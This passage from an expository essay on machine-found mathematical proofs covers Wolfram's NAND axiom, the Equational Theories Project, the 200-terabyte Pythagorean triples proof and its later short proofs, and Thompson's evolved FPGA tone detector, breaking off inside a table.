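Wolfram calls the other kind of step bisubstitution. It uses unification, so the prover may also fill in variables in the equation that it is rewriting. Take (x·x)·(y·x) = x and a copy of it with other letters, (u·u)·(v·u) = u. The prover wants to use the copy on the x·x at the start of the first equation. As it stands, x·x doesn't have the form (u·u)·(v·u). It does if x is both u·u and v·u, which requires v to be u. The first equation then reads

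((u·u)·(u·u))·(y·(u·u)) = u·u

and the copy reduces its opening bracket to u. The new lemma is u·(y·(u·u)) = u·u.

Wolfram attributes 47 of the 101 lemmas in the proof of commutativity to ordinary substitution and 54 to bisubstitution. Bisubstitution tends to lengthen lemmas and is more common early in the proof, while ordinary substitution tends to shorten them and is more common towards the end.

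The proof uses few of the possible lemmas. Combining the axiom with itself once by bisubstitution gives 24 new lemmas, of which the proof uses 4. The next round gives 31,431, of which it uses 13, or about one in 2,400. Ordinary substitution gives 16 and then 5,062 over the same two rounds, and the proof uses none of them. Wolfram got these totals by listing every possible consequence, so they don't show how many lemmas the prover generated and discarded. But the prover did have to keep a list of candidates, which grew roughly exponentially and levelled off at just over a million shortly before it found the proof.

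Lemmas also save a great deal of repetition. Wolfram rewrote the proof without them, as a single chain that gets from a·b to b·a using only the axiom. The chain has 83,314 steps. The expression grows to 63,245 symbols near the middle, then shrinks back to three.

### Attempts to explain it

Wolfram challenged his readers to understand the proof well enough to follow and reproduce it, ideally with a moment of "aha!". He had tried several approaches himself.

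Naming the most common expressions, in case NAND was an awkward notation, barely shortened the proof. Naming n(n(3x) + x) had helped with the Robbins proof because that expression was meant to be zero, but no expression here seems to have a similar role.

Wolfram also looked for recurring lemmas that might make the proof easier to follow, as familiar theorems do in mathematicians' long proofs. He had his software prove 1,341 short statements about NAND from the axiom. The proofs contained about 200,000 lemmas in total but only about 1,200 different ones, and 49 of these appeared in every proof. Many of the 49 are long formulas from the opening rounds of bisubstitution and resemble nothing in the literature. When he let the prover assume all 49, its proof of commutativity still needed 51 lemmas and was no easier to understand.

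He also looked at which operations satisfy each lemma. Of the 16 possible operations on two values, only NAND and NOR satisfy the axiom, while 8 satisfy the commutative law. Wolfram found no pattern he could describe simply in which operations satisfy the lemmas between the two.

He then asked language models for a proof, and they often gave a wrong one. A typical attempt assumed that grouping makes no difference, which is false for NAND, since (0·0)·1 is 0 and 0·(0·1) is 1. When he gave them the finished proof and asked for an explanation, they wrote a general introduction, and if he pressed for details they eventually repeated what he had given them. They also suggested links between the lemmas and other parts of algebra, none of which quite fitted, and sometimes interpreted lemmas that were not in the proof. These models dated from January 2025 or earlier, and language models have become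 much better at mathematics since then, so the tests are poor evidence about current ones.

Nobody seems to have published an answer to the challenge. In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, Burris, Roberts and Le Floch (2025) discussed the essay with other mathematicians on a public forum between May and September 2025. They discussed credit for the result and similar equations for other operations, but did not try to explain the proof.

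The nearest thing to an answer may be the Lean community's *Minimal Sheffer stroke axioms for Boolean algebra*, although it concerns the sister law. It follows Otter's derivation of commutativity and condenses it into eleven lemmas. The last of these is commutativity itself, and the two equations that produce it are easy to read:

x·((y·x)·x) = y·x

x·((y·x)·x) = x·y

The left sides are the same, so x·y = y·x. The expression on the left even makes sense as logic, and a person could have thought of it. (y·x)·x means "if x then y", so the whole expression means that x and "if x then y" are not both true, which is the same as saying that x and y are not both true.

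The beginning is much harder to understand. The first line that Otter derives in the published proof has 37 symbols and no obvious meaning. Ten of the eleven Lean lemmas are named after line numbers in Otter's proof, such as "eq74", which suggests that whoever named them didn't know what the lemmas do.

Still, the sister law gives some reason to think that Wolfram's proof is longer than it has to be. McCune and colleagues reach Sheffer's axioms from it in 66 steps, with commutativity on the twentieth line. The comparison with 307 isn't fair, because the starting law is different and they had shortened their proof over many runs. But they also write that Otter's proofs are usually longer than necessary, sometimes much longer, and they suspected that theirs could be shortened further. Wolfram's software has the same weakness. When he gave it lemmas he knew were two steps from the axiom, it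 most often took four steps to prove them, and once took fifteen.

### Was it the only surprise?

Wolfram writes that, to his knowledge, his axiom is the only truly unexpected result that anyone has first found with an automated theorem prover. The Robbins theorem doesn't refute this, since Robbins had conjectured it sixty years earlier. The Otter group's other work from the same year is a more serious problem for the claim. Besides the sister law, McCune and colleagues found that this equation is enough for all of Boolean algebra in terms of "or" and "not":

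n(n(n(x + y) + z) + n(x + n(n(z) + n(z + u)))) = z

The axiom has 22 symbols. Mathematicians had known since 1973 how to construct single axioms for Boolean algebra, but applying the method directly usually gave enormous equations, sometimes with tens of millions of symbols. McCune had used provers to find axioms with 131 symbols for "or" and "not" and 105 for NAND. The 22-symbol axiom came from a search much like Wolfram's. Programs generated equations and discarded those that a non-Boolean structure satisfied. Otter then spent up to ten seconds on each remaining equation, searching for any familiar Boolean law. If it found one, the group tried to find a full proof. The search produced ten axioms of this length, none of which had been conjectured before.

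It is hard to see why Wolfram's equation should count as unexpected if these do not. His may have been the first, by some months. Other cases are borderline. For example, *XCB, the Last of the Shortest Single Axioms* reports that Otter helped settle whether a particular formula is a single axiom for the logic of "if and only if". This had long been an open question, so people were waiting for an answer but did not know what it would be.

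In both Wolfram's search and the "or" and "not" search, the equation came from a program that listed equations, and the prover only showed that it was strong enough. Wolfram's own contribution was to expect that such a crude search might succeed. He says he expected this because he had spent nearly two decades watching very simple programs do complicated things.

Mathematicians working by hand had also found shortest axioms and written proofs that only manipulate symbols. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) describes how the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz found the shortest single axiom for the logic of "if … then" in 1936. His proof, published in 1948, has 29 steps, each consisting of one or two applications of a fixed rule to earlier formulas. The Wolfram proof is much longer, and its lemmas came from a list of candidates far too large for anyone to keep by hand.

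### Can a theorem lack an explanation?

Wolfram also claims that the theorem may have no explanation that people can follow. His term for this is computational irreducibility, meaning that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to go through all the steps. He thinks the axiom probably "just happens to be true" in this sense, and he rather doubts that anyone will make the proof understandable.

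Part of the argument is sound. No program can decide, for every pair of equations, whether one implies the other. If a formula could calculate an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof from the lengths of the two equations, a program could try every proof up to that limit and answer "no" if none worked. Since no such program can exist, the formula can't exist either. For any limit calculated from the lengths of the equations, some true implications have only longer proofs, and some of those proofs will be too long for anyone to read.

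This does not apply to the equations of Boolean algebra. Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that proofs in logic are all of limited length, and a truth table settles any given equation. The theorem about his axiom states that one equation implies the others, and its proof can't use truth tables. Theorems of this type can require unreadably long proofs, but Wolfram has a proof of this one with 307 steps. People do read proofs of that length, but in this case they lack a reason for the steps.

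A long formal proof can also become short once somebody finds the right concept. Wolfram gives the example of cubic equations, where the best way to find real solutions can be to introduce complex numbers that cancel at the end. He says such abstractions have usually appeared in the history of mathematics, sometimes after centuries. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because mathematicians tend to lose interest in subjects where they haven't found good abstractions, so the record is biased towards success.

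That is a good reason not to assume an explanation exists, but it doesn't show that there is none. Wolfram reports that nobody has made much progress in twenty-five years, which would be easier to interpret if we knew how many people had seriously tried.

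## Twenty-two million algebra questions put to provers and people

The Robbins problem and Wolfram's axiom are well known partly because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how provers and people usually compare. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, is a much broader sample. More than fifty people used provers and other programs to answer about 22 million algebra questions, none of them chosen for being unusual.

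### Laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. There are no other conditions, so order and grouping may both matter. A finite magma is a multiplication table whose entries can be any elements of the set. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x·y = y·x. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

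One counterexample is enough to refute an implication. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) uses averages to show that commutativity does not imply associativity. Averaging is commutative because the order of two numbers does not affect their average. It is not associative, because averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

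A true implication needs a proof. The law (x·x)·y = y·x implies commutativity, for example, and Equational Theories' *Implications between selected laws*, a chapter of the project's online blueprint, has a short argument:

1. Put x·x in place of y. This gives (x·x)·(x·x) = (x·x)·x, and the law turns the right side into x·x. So any square s satisfies s·s = s.
2. Put s in place of x. Then (s·s)·y = y·s, and since s·s = s, this means s·y = y·s. Squares commute with everything.
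3. Put y·y in place of y. Then (x·x)·(y·y) = (y·y)·x, which is x·y by the law. In the same way (y·y)·(x·x) = y·x. The left sides are equal because squares commute, so x·y = y·x.

The project took every law that uses the operation at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, not counting copies with renamed variables or swapped sides. (Wolfram's axiom and its sister law use the operation six times, so they are not included.) Asking whether each law implies each of the others gives 22,028,942 questions.

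*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8,178,279 implications are true, or 37.12% of the full set, which also pairs each law with itself. Most of them follow from others, because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C, and because reversing every product in two laws doesn't change whether one implies the other. Only 10,657 of the true implications needed a direct proof, and 586,925 of the false ones needed a direct refutation. Lean checked all of these, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest.

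### What the programs settled

By 4 October 2024, nine days into the project, proofs checked in Lean covered every true implication. Nobody could know this at the time, because any implication still open might also have been true.

Programs also refuted most of the false implications by trying small tables. There are about 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements, and checking them all took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of the tables refute 13,632,566 implications, which is 98.4% of the false ones. (Bolan and colleagues give 96.3%, which matches their count for tables with up to three elements.)

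There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to check, so people chose particular kinds of table for the computers to scan. One productive kind has the form x·y = ax + by, with whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p. With p = 11, a = 1 and b = 7, the law x = y·(((x·y)·x)·y) holds, but x = x·x fails, since 1·1 = 8. A person thought of using this form, and a program could then try different combinations of p, a and b.

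After the project ended, Mikoláš Janota tested how many of the questions a single program could answer alone. He ran Vampire, a saturation prover that can also search for finite counterexamples, on every pair of laws separately, without inferring any answer from the others. Vampire proved all 8,173,585 true implications between different laws, all but 2,390 of them within the shortest time limit. The longest limit was ten minutes. It also refuted 13,854,295 of the false implications. The 1,062 implications it left unsolved are all false. Its other answers imply that 22 of these are false, which leaves 1,040 that its results don't settle.

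On this sample, a prover needs no human help with the true implications and fails on fewer than one in ten thousand of the false ones. These results measure Vampire's ability rather than its contribution to the project. Equational Theories' *Using the Vampire theorem prover* credits it with 1,775 implications, after removing those that follow from others. The percentages also make the false implications look easier than they were, because one table can refute thousands of them at once. Bolan and colleagues estimate that perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own.

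True and false implications differ because every true one has a finite proof, which a complete saturation prover will eventually find, while a false one may have only infinite counterexamples. In 820 of the project's cases, the implication holds for every finite magma but fails for some infinite one.

Saturation can sometimes refute false implications that have no finite counterexample. *Case Study* (2026) counts 304 false implications that Vampire refuted only by running out of new consequences to derive, and 196 of them have no finite counterexample. Programs do much better when finite counterexamples are enough. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) covers a related set of laws for which every false implication has a finite counterexample, and a program could find them all.

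### Building an infinite table

An infinite table can't be written out in full, so it has to be described, and people supplied most of the ideas for these descriptions. They often started with a few entries that break the unwanted law, then filled the blanks one at a time, adding new elements as needed. Bolan and colleagues use this method to show that E73, the law x = y·(y·(x·y)), does not imply E4380, the law x·(x·x) = (x·x)·x.

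The table starts with four entries: 0·0 = 1, 0·1 = 2, 0·2 = 0 and 1·0 = 3. These break E4380, because 0·(0·0) is 0·1, which is 2, while (0·0)·0 is 1·0, which is 3. The remaining task is to fill in the rest of the table without breaking E73.

To fill a blank a·b, take a number c that is not yet in the table and set a·b = c. If b is already in the table as a product d·a, then E73 requires a·(a·(d·a)) = d, so also set a·c = d. For example, the table has 1·0 = 3, so filling the blank 0·3 with the new number 4 also requires 0·4 = 1. E73 then holds for this case: 0·(0·(1·0)) = 0·(0·3) = 0·4 = 1.

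The procedure would get stuck if 3 were also some other product d·0, because 0·4 would then need two different values, so no number may appear twice in a column. A second rule, that x·y never equals y, removes some awkward special cases. The four starting entries and every later step obey both rules. Going through all the pairs in turn eventually fills every blank, producing an infinite magma that satisfies E73 but not E4380.

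E73 forces the rule about columns but not the other rule. Bolan and colleagues could not fully automate the choice of such optional rules, which they call "inspired". Provers could still test a guess. If a prover derived the unwanted law from the existing rules plus the new one, the new rule had to be discarded. People were also bad at checking their own constructions because they easily overlooked special cases, and provers and Lean often found gaps.

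Tao's *713, 1289, 1447* (2024) lists eight refutations that relied on large computer-generated sets of rules, which a SAT solver had verified. Such sets could be hard to convert into Lean efficiently, and for some refutations the project's members wrote shorter ones by hand.

The hardest implication to refute was that E1729 implies E817. In November 2024 it was one of two questions still open, not counting mirror images. The following March, in *Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817*, Tao (2025) asked for volunteers to help formalize the refutation, the original project's last remaining task. The whole effort took several months and combined many of the project's methods, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025.

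Programs have since started to build infinite tables as well. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) describes infinite magmas using finite lists of rules found by a search program, and reports 28 new classifications of laws with five operations. It also cites a benchmark on which automatic tools produced 110 proofs but only four counterexamples of this kind, so the imbalance remained.

### Making a prover's proof readable

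The counts show who found an answer, but not whether anyone can follow it. The project's best example of an unreadable proof concerned E1689:

x = (y·x)·((x·z)·z)

Any magma that satisfies this law has only one element. The same is true of 1,496 of the 4,694 laws, often for an obvious reason. Equational Theories' *Equivalence with the constant and singleton laws* lists 815 such laws for which a simple substitution gives an equation with x alone on one side and no x on the other. Since x can be any element while the other side stays the same, all elements are equal.

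E953, which is x = y·((z·x)·(z·z)), takes only slightly more work. For any element a, let b = a·a and c = b·b. Setting x and z to a gives a = y·c for every y. Setting z to b gives x = y·((b·x)·c). Since (b·x)·c equals a by the first result, x = y·a for every x and y, and again the right side does not contain x.

No proof that short works for E1689. All the known proofs had come from computers, and project member Bruno Le Floch described the one in the blueprint as a translation of an automated prover's proof "with zero insight". In May 2025, he posted a readable replacement in *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2*.

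The version now in the blueprint writes f(x, y) for (x·y)·y, so the law becomes x = (y·x)·f(x, z). It then states its main step, which is to find, for every element t, some w with f(t, w) = t. Given such a w, the rest is easy. The law gives t = (y·t)·f(t, w) = (y·t)·t, so f(y, t) = t for all y and t. That simplifies the law to x = (y·x)·z. Replacing y with y·v gives x = ((y·v)·x)·z, and by the simplified law the part in the outer brackets is v. So x = v·z for every x, which means all elements are equal.

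Finding w takes more steps. Write t³ for (t·t)·t and t⁵ for (t³·t)·t, so that f(t, t) = t³ and f(t³, t) = t⁵.

1. By the law, (v·t)·f(t, u) = t. Applying the law to the element f(t, u) therefore gives f(t, u) = t·f(f(t, u), z).
2. Let z be f(u, v). By the law, f(t, u)·z = u, so f(f(t, u), z) is u·f(u, v). This gives f(t, u) = t·(u·f(u, v)) for every v.
3. Step 1 with u and z both equal to t gives t³ = t·t⁵. So f(t, t⁵) = (t·t⁵)·t⁵ = t³·t⁵.
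4. Step 2 with u = t³ and v = t gives f(t, t³) = t·(t³·t⁵) = t·f(t, t⁵). Call this element w.
5. Step 2 with u = t and v = t⁵ gives t³ = t·w. So f(t, w) = (t·w)·w = t³·w = t³·f(t, t³), and by the law this is t.

A reader now knows what each part is for and can stop between parts, as with the lemmas people added to EQP's proof. The abbreviation helps more than Wolfram's did, because f is already in the law and the whole proof is about simplifying it. It is still hard to give a reason for choosing w, other than that it works. Le Floch had taken some of his first ideas for lemmas from Prover9, and he wasn't sure whether his proof still counted as computer-assisted.

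Tao formalized Le Floch's first version in 48 minutes with the help of automated tools. He wrote that he had justified each line "without any conception of the big picture", so a person can check even a readable proof without understanding it.

A week later he posted the true implication that had been hardest for Vampire, E650 implies E448, as a challenge for programs that formalize proofs. By the next day Le Floch had outlined a readable proof, again with a computer's help. These cases show that a proof can be unreadable just because nobody has worked on it yet. They are weaker evidence about Wolfram's axiom, because E1689 is a much easier problem, which one automatic tool for Lean can prove without guidance.

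### The last finite case

When Bolan and colleagues published their report in December 2025, one question about finite magmas was still open, apart from its mirror image. It was whether E677 implies E255:

- E677: x = y·(x·((y·x)·y))
- E255: x = ((x·x)·x)·x

The answer was already known to be no for infinite magmas. They guessed that it was also no for finite ones, but most of their methods could not produce a counterexample.

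A year earlier, a prover had helped people understand the problem. In the discussion that Tao (2024) opened in *FINITE*, José Brox posted a Prover9 proof that E677 implies E255 under an extra assumption. Matthew Bolan and Tao shortened the proof to a few lines the same day. E677 puts every element in each row of the table, so no row of a finite table has repeats, and y·p = y·q implies p = q. Suppose that y·x = x. Then E677 becomes x = y·(x·(x·y)), and cancelling y gives x = x·(x·y). E677 with both variables set to x gives x = x·(x·((x·x)·x)), and cancelling x twice gives y = (x·x)·x. Since y·x = x, this is E255.

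A counterexample therefore had to contain an element x for which no y gives y·x = x. Equational Theories' *Equation 677* proves that tables of the form ax + by + c contain no such element. Douglas McNeil tried an evolutionary search, removing entries from known tables and looking for different ways to complete them. He got the original table back if he removed too few entries, and contradictions he couldn't repair if he removed more. He concluded that useful tables were too rare, or took too long to reach, for mutation to work.

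Members of the project spent more than a year building a library of finite magmas that satisfy E677. In early December 2026 a counterexample with 377 elements appeared, according to *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Smaller ones soon followed, down to one with 197 elements, whose table has 38,809 entries. So E677 does not imply E255 for finite magmas either. David Roberts, who wrote the post, says the discovery used AI, but he also mentions the long period in which people experimented and collected examples.

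## The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples

A short program can quickly check a counterexample like the one for E677. A proof that no example exists has to rule out every candidate, so it can be extremely long. In May 2016 three computer scientists published such a proof that fills almost 200 terabytes. According to CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016), it is as large as all the digital texts in the Library of Congress, and a person would need 10 billion years to read it.

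A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof settles whether the positive whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised this question by 1980, and Graham offered $100 for an answer. Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue avoids an all-red triple, because two odd squares add up to an even number, but it makes 6, 8 and 10 all blue.

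Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 have a suitable colouring, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 do not. Before this, the best colouring reached 7,664, and nobody knew whether there was a limit. Some earlier work had conjectured that no limit existed.

### From triples to constraints

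To turn the question into a SAT problem, give each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then produces two constraints:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅ (at least one of them is red)
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅ (at least one of them is blue)

Every other triple produces a pair of the same form. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, so the full list has 18,944 constraints.

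Heule and colleagues first shortened the list of triples. If a number belonged to only one triple, they could set that triple aside, because the number could take whichever colour was needed once the other two had colours. Removing a triple may leave another number in only one triple, so they repeated the step until 7,336 triples remained. They also made 2,520 red, since swapping the two colours throughout any solution gives another solution.

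There were still too many colourings to try them all. The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits, according to the project's web page, *Introduction for the general public*.

### Splitting and learning

Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, explain the reasoning with a smaller problem. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c and the three numbers are different. There are 512 colourings, but three failed attempts are enough to exclude them all:

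1. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 is red (1 + 2 = 3), 4 is red (1 + 3 = 4), 6 is blue (2 + 4 = 6), 7 is red (1 + 6 = 7) and 9 is red (3 + 6 = 9). But now 2 + 7 = 9 is all red. So 1 or 3 must be red.
2. Suppose 1 and 5 are both blue. By the first result, 3 is red. Also 4 is red (1 + 4 = 5), 6 is red (1 + 5 = 6), 2 is blue (2 + 4 = 6) and 7 is red (2 + 5 = 7). But now 3 + 4 = 7 is all red. So 1 or 5 must be red.
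3. Suppose 1 is blue. By the first two results, 3 and 5 are red. Then 2 is blue (2 + 3 = 5), 8 is blue (3 + 5 = 8), 6 is red (2 + 6 = 8) and 9 is red (1 + 8 = 9). But now 3 + 6 = 9 is all red. So 1 must be red.

The same argument with the colours swapped shows that 1 must be blue, so no colouring works. The conclusions of the first two steps are learned clauses, the constraints that a SAT solver adds after a dead end.

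Clause learning works well when guesses lead to contradictions quickly. At the start of the Pythagorean problem they don't, so Heule and colleagues used a method called cube-and-conquer, which first divides the problem into cases that are easy enough for clause learning:

1. A "look-ahead" program tries both colours for a number and follows the consequences. If 3 is red, for example, the second constraint above shrinks to "4 or 5 is blue". The program gives each of these new two-number constraints a weight, and prefers to split on a number for which both colours produce a high total.
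2. Repeated splitting gives a tree of cases. Each case is a list of assumptions about particular numbers, called a cube. The first round produced exactly a million cubes, with between 12 and 49 assumptions each.
3. The program splits every cube again, which gives billions of smaller ones.
4. A clause-learning solver works through the smaller cubes and looks for a contradiction in each. It keeps what it has learned from one when it moves on to the next within the same original cube.
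5. The solver writes its learned clauses to a file, and a separate program checks them.

Splitting took 21,900 hours of processor time and solving took 13,200. The whole job took about two days on 800 processor cores in parallel. Heule estimates in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that the method left roughly 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) colourings to check.

That efficiency came partly from Heule, who adjusted the constants in the look-ahead program's weighting formula by hand. This cut the estimate for the whole job from about 300,000 hours with the standard settings to about 35,000. Like McCune's tuning of EQP, the adjustment relied on knowing how the search behaved and required no new theorem about Pythagorean triples.

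### Checking 200 terabytes

A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is easy to check, but a solver's report that no colouring exists up to 7,825 could be due to a bug. *Brute trust* (Heule, 2018) describes a technique in one of the strongest solvers of its time that had passed tests on a million small problems. After studying the code for a few weeks, Heule constructed a solvable problem that the program would have reported as having no solution. The error was in the idea behind the technique as well as in the code.

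We can check the proof without trusting the solver. To test the learned clause "1 or 3 is red", the checker makes both numbers blue and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, as in the first step above. The file only has to list the clauses, because the checker can work out the justification for each. The checker also has to confirm that the million cubes cover every possibility. The program that generated the original constraints has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by reading it.

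Checking the proof took about 16,000 hours of processor time. The proof was still 14 terabytes after compression, which was too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte compressed list of the cubes instead. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Three formally verified checkers, two of them built by independent groups, later confirmed the result. Heule has since produced a proof about ten times larger, for a five-colour problem about the equation a + b = c.

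### Why 7,825?

Every step in this proof is trivial, whereas EQP's saturation proof was short but its lines were hard to follow. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Heule compared a SAT problem to a very large sudoku, and the deductions in the small example are the kind that sudoku players make all the time. Mathematicians also split proofs into cases, so the search differs from human thinking mainly in its scale and in how it chooses the cases.

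What the proof lacks is a reason why the break comes at 7,825. Heule and colleagues did find part of one. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825².

The first equation requires 7,825 to be blue and the second requires it to be red. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and it explains why 7,825 has no possible colour if the colours of the other four numbers are fixed, but not why those colours are fixed. With a short proof of that, the theorem would follow in one line, so nearly all the difficulty is in proving it.

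### Trust without understanding

Heule told Quanta that Timothy Gowers had called the work "the most disgusting proof ever". This is Heule's recollection, but it fits what Ganesalingam and Gowers had written about EQP's proof. Heule also complains in *Brute trust* that *Nature*'s article on the result focused on the lack of understanding and described his algorithms as only "ticking off possibilities".

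He replies in the interview that "understanding in mathematics is highly overrated". No living mathematician understands all of mathematics. People build on results because they trust whoever checked them, and he thinks a machine-checked proof deserves more trust than most proofs on paper. This is a good argument for accepting the theorem, which few people seem to dispute, but it is a weaker reply to Gowers. When mathematicians rely on a result they haven't studied, somebody else has usually understood it and can often say which parts of the argument would work for a different problem, but nobody can do this for the 200-terabyte proof.

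The argument from safety is stronger. Heule imagines two designs for a complex critical system, one that a program can prove safe and one that no available method can. He would choose the first, even if nobody knew why it was safe, and it is hard to disagree. Hardware companies already use SAT solvers to look for design errors, and finding a bug this way is much like finding a colouring. But while the Pythagorean question fits into 19 lines of code, a definition of "safe" for a railway may be long and may omit something important, so people still have to understand what the program proved, even if they can't follow the proof.

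Heule also thinks that huge proofs can contribute to understanding, because a checker can identify which constraints a proof used. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found 1,581 points in the plane that need at least five colours if points at distance 1 must have different colours. By trimming the computer proof, Heule found a set of 553 points that also needs at least five. He and Kullmann admit that identifying the used constraints is less informative for problems like the Pythagorean one, where proofs tend to use a large share of them.

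### Alien truths

Heule and Kullmann call a true statement "alien" if it is short but has only very long proofs. They place theorems on a scale:

| Category | How people know it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A proof on paper | Any colouring with finitely many colours contains a one-coloured solution of a + b = c |
| Weakly human | People design and understand the cases, and a computer checks them | The four-colour theorem |
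| Weakly alien | People set up the cases, but there are billions | A sudoku needs at least 17 starting digits |
| Alien | Listing the cases is hopeless, but a solver finds a way to split them | Any two-colouring of 1 to 1,132 contains six equally spaced numbers of one colour |
| Strongly alien | As above, and there is no other proof that any limit exists | The two-colour Pythagorean theorem, as of 2017 |
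| Extra alien | No computer will ever complete a proof | Possibly the three-colour Pythagorean question |

The scale's weakness is that an alien truth by definition has no short proof, but Heule and Kullmann could only go by the proofs that people had found so far. They write that it would be very important to show that some natural statement is alien, and they don't claim to have done so for the Pythagorean triples statement. They also mention a case that had already moved down the scale. SAT solvers settled one instance of the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of +1 and −1, and an ordinary mathematical proof of the general statement came later.

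In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule criticized the "stubborn assumption" that compact proofs always exist, and suggested that the Pythagorean triples theorem might have no proof shorter than a terabyte.

### The short proofs of 2026

In the 2025 interview, Heule proposed combining SAT solvers with language models and Lean. The language model would suggest how to break a theorem into lemmas. The SAT solver would prove each lemma or return a counterexample, preferably a small one, so the model could improve its suggestion. Lean would check the pieces and confirm that together they prove the theorem. Heule also wanted language models to translate problems into constraints, work he had been doing with mathematicians who had thought about the problems for years.

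Ten months later, a language model found a new proof of the two-colour theorem. Leng (2026) credits the proof to ChatGPT in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, and his account doesn't mention a SAT solver or Lean. He first asked the model to prove the theorem for any finite number of colours, and attached an unpublished manuscript with partial progress. After ten hours it had neither a proof nor a disproof. He then asked for a new proof of the two-colour case, and it produced the argument that he later rewrote in more detail.

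The central idea takes only a few lines. If red counts as +1 and blue as −1, each triple gives three products, one for each pair of its numbers. When the triple is all one colour, the products are all 1 and sum to 3. Otherwise two numbers match and the third differs, so the products are 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. Multiplying a triple by any whole number gives another triple, as 3, 4, 5 gives 6, 8, 10 and 9, 12, 15. So if no triple is all one colour, the sum is −1 for every multiple, and its average over the multiples is also −1.

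Leng then averages again, over a carefully chosen family of triples. In the limit, each of the three pairs contributes zero or a positive amount, so their sum can't be −1, which is a contradiction. Most of the work is in proving that no contribution is negative. This step uses tools from human research on pairs. *Partition regularity of Pythagorean pairs* (Frantzikinakis, Klurman and Moreira, 2025), part of that research, showed that in any colouring with finitely many colours, some triple contains two numbers of the same colour.

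Heule had told Quanta that people are uniquely good at "conceptual reframing". Working with pairs of colours instead of whole triples is a reframing. It seems to have come from the model, although people had developed the tools that made it useful.

At the end of September, Wesley (2026) gave a different proof in *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples*. It is seven pages long and uses no long computation or difficult analysis. So Graham's question has a short answer, and by Heule and Kullmann's definition the theorem is no longer strongly alien. Finding such a proof took ten years, which is a reason to be careful about calling other machine proofs inexplicable, including the one for Wolfram's axiom.

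Leng's argument depends on limits and doesn't identify 7,825 as the point where the colouring has to break down. Heule and Kullmann had written in 2017 that a short proof might turn up for the theorem but probably not for the exact number.

*Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026) notes that, for three colours, it is still unknown whether a limit exists, let alone what it is. Heule and Kullmann found a three-colouring that works for the first ten million numbers, so any limit is above that. Leng's calculation with +1 and −1 applies only to two colours.

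## Evolved circuits that used the physics of their surroundings

Unlike the validity of a proof, a circuit's behaviour depends on heat, wiring and small flaws in its components, so a circuit that passes its test in one laboratory may fail in another. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, let a genetic algorithm use such effects by testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. Thompson (1996) describes the best-known result, a circuit that distinguishes between two tones, in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*.

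### A tone detector without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. A string of bits in the chip's memory determined what each cell computed and which of its four neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid. Each cell needed 18 bits, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The algorithm could try any string because none could damage the chip.

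The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) or 10 kHz. The circuit was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and none of the external components that engineers use for timing. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, whereas one cycle of the input lasts about 100 microseconds at 10 kHz and about 1,000 at 1 kHz. Thompson writes that many people thought the task was impossible.

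The algorithm started with 50 random strings. To score one, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each of the two tones in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, regardless of which was higher. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents picked by rank, with a 70% chance of crossover and an average of 2.7 mutated bits per string.

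In Thompson's earlier attempts, the fitness function recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. Those attempts failed, probably because small improvements did not raise a circuit's score. Using average voltages solved that problem, but a circuit that merely copied its input to its output then scored slightly above zero because of small effects in the measurement. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson recalibrated the two averages so that copying scored zero.

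Each test took five seconds, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project. This is how the best circuit's output changed:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts | Constant 5 volts |
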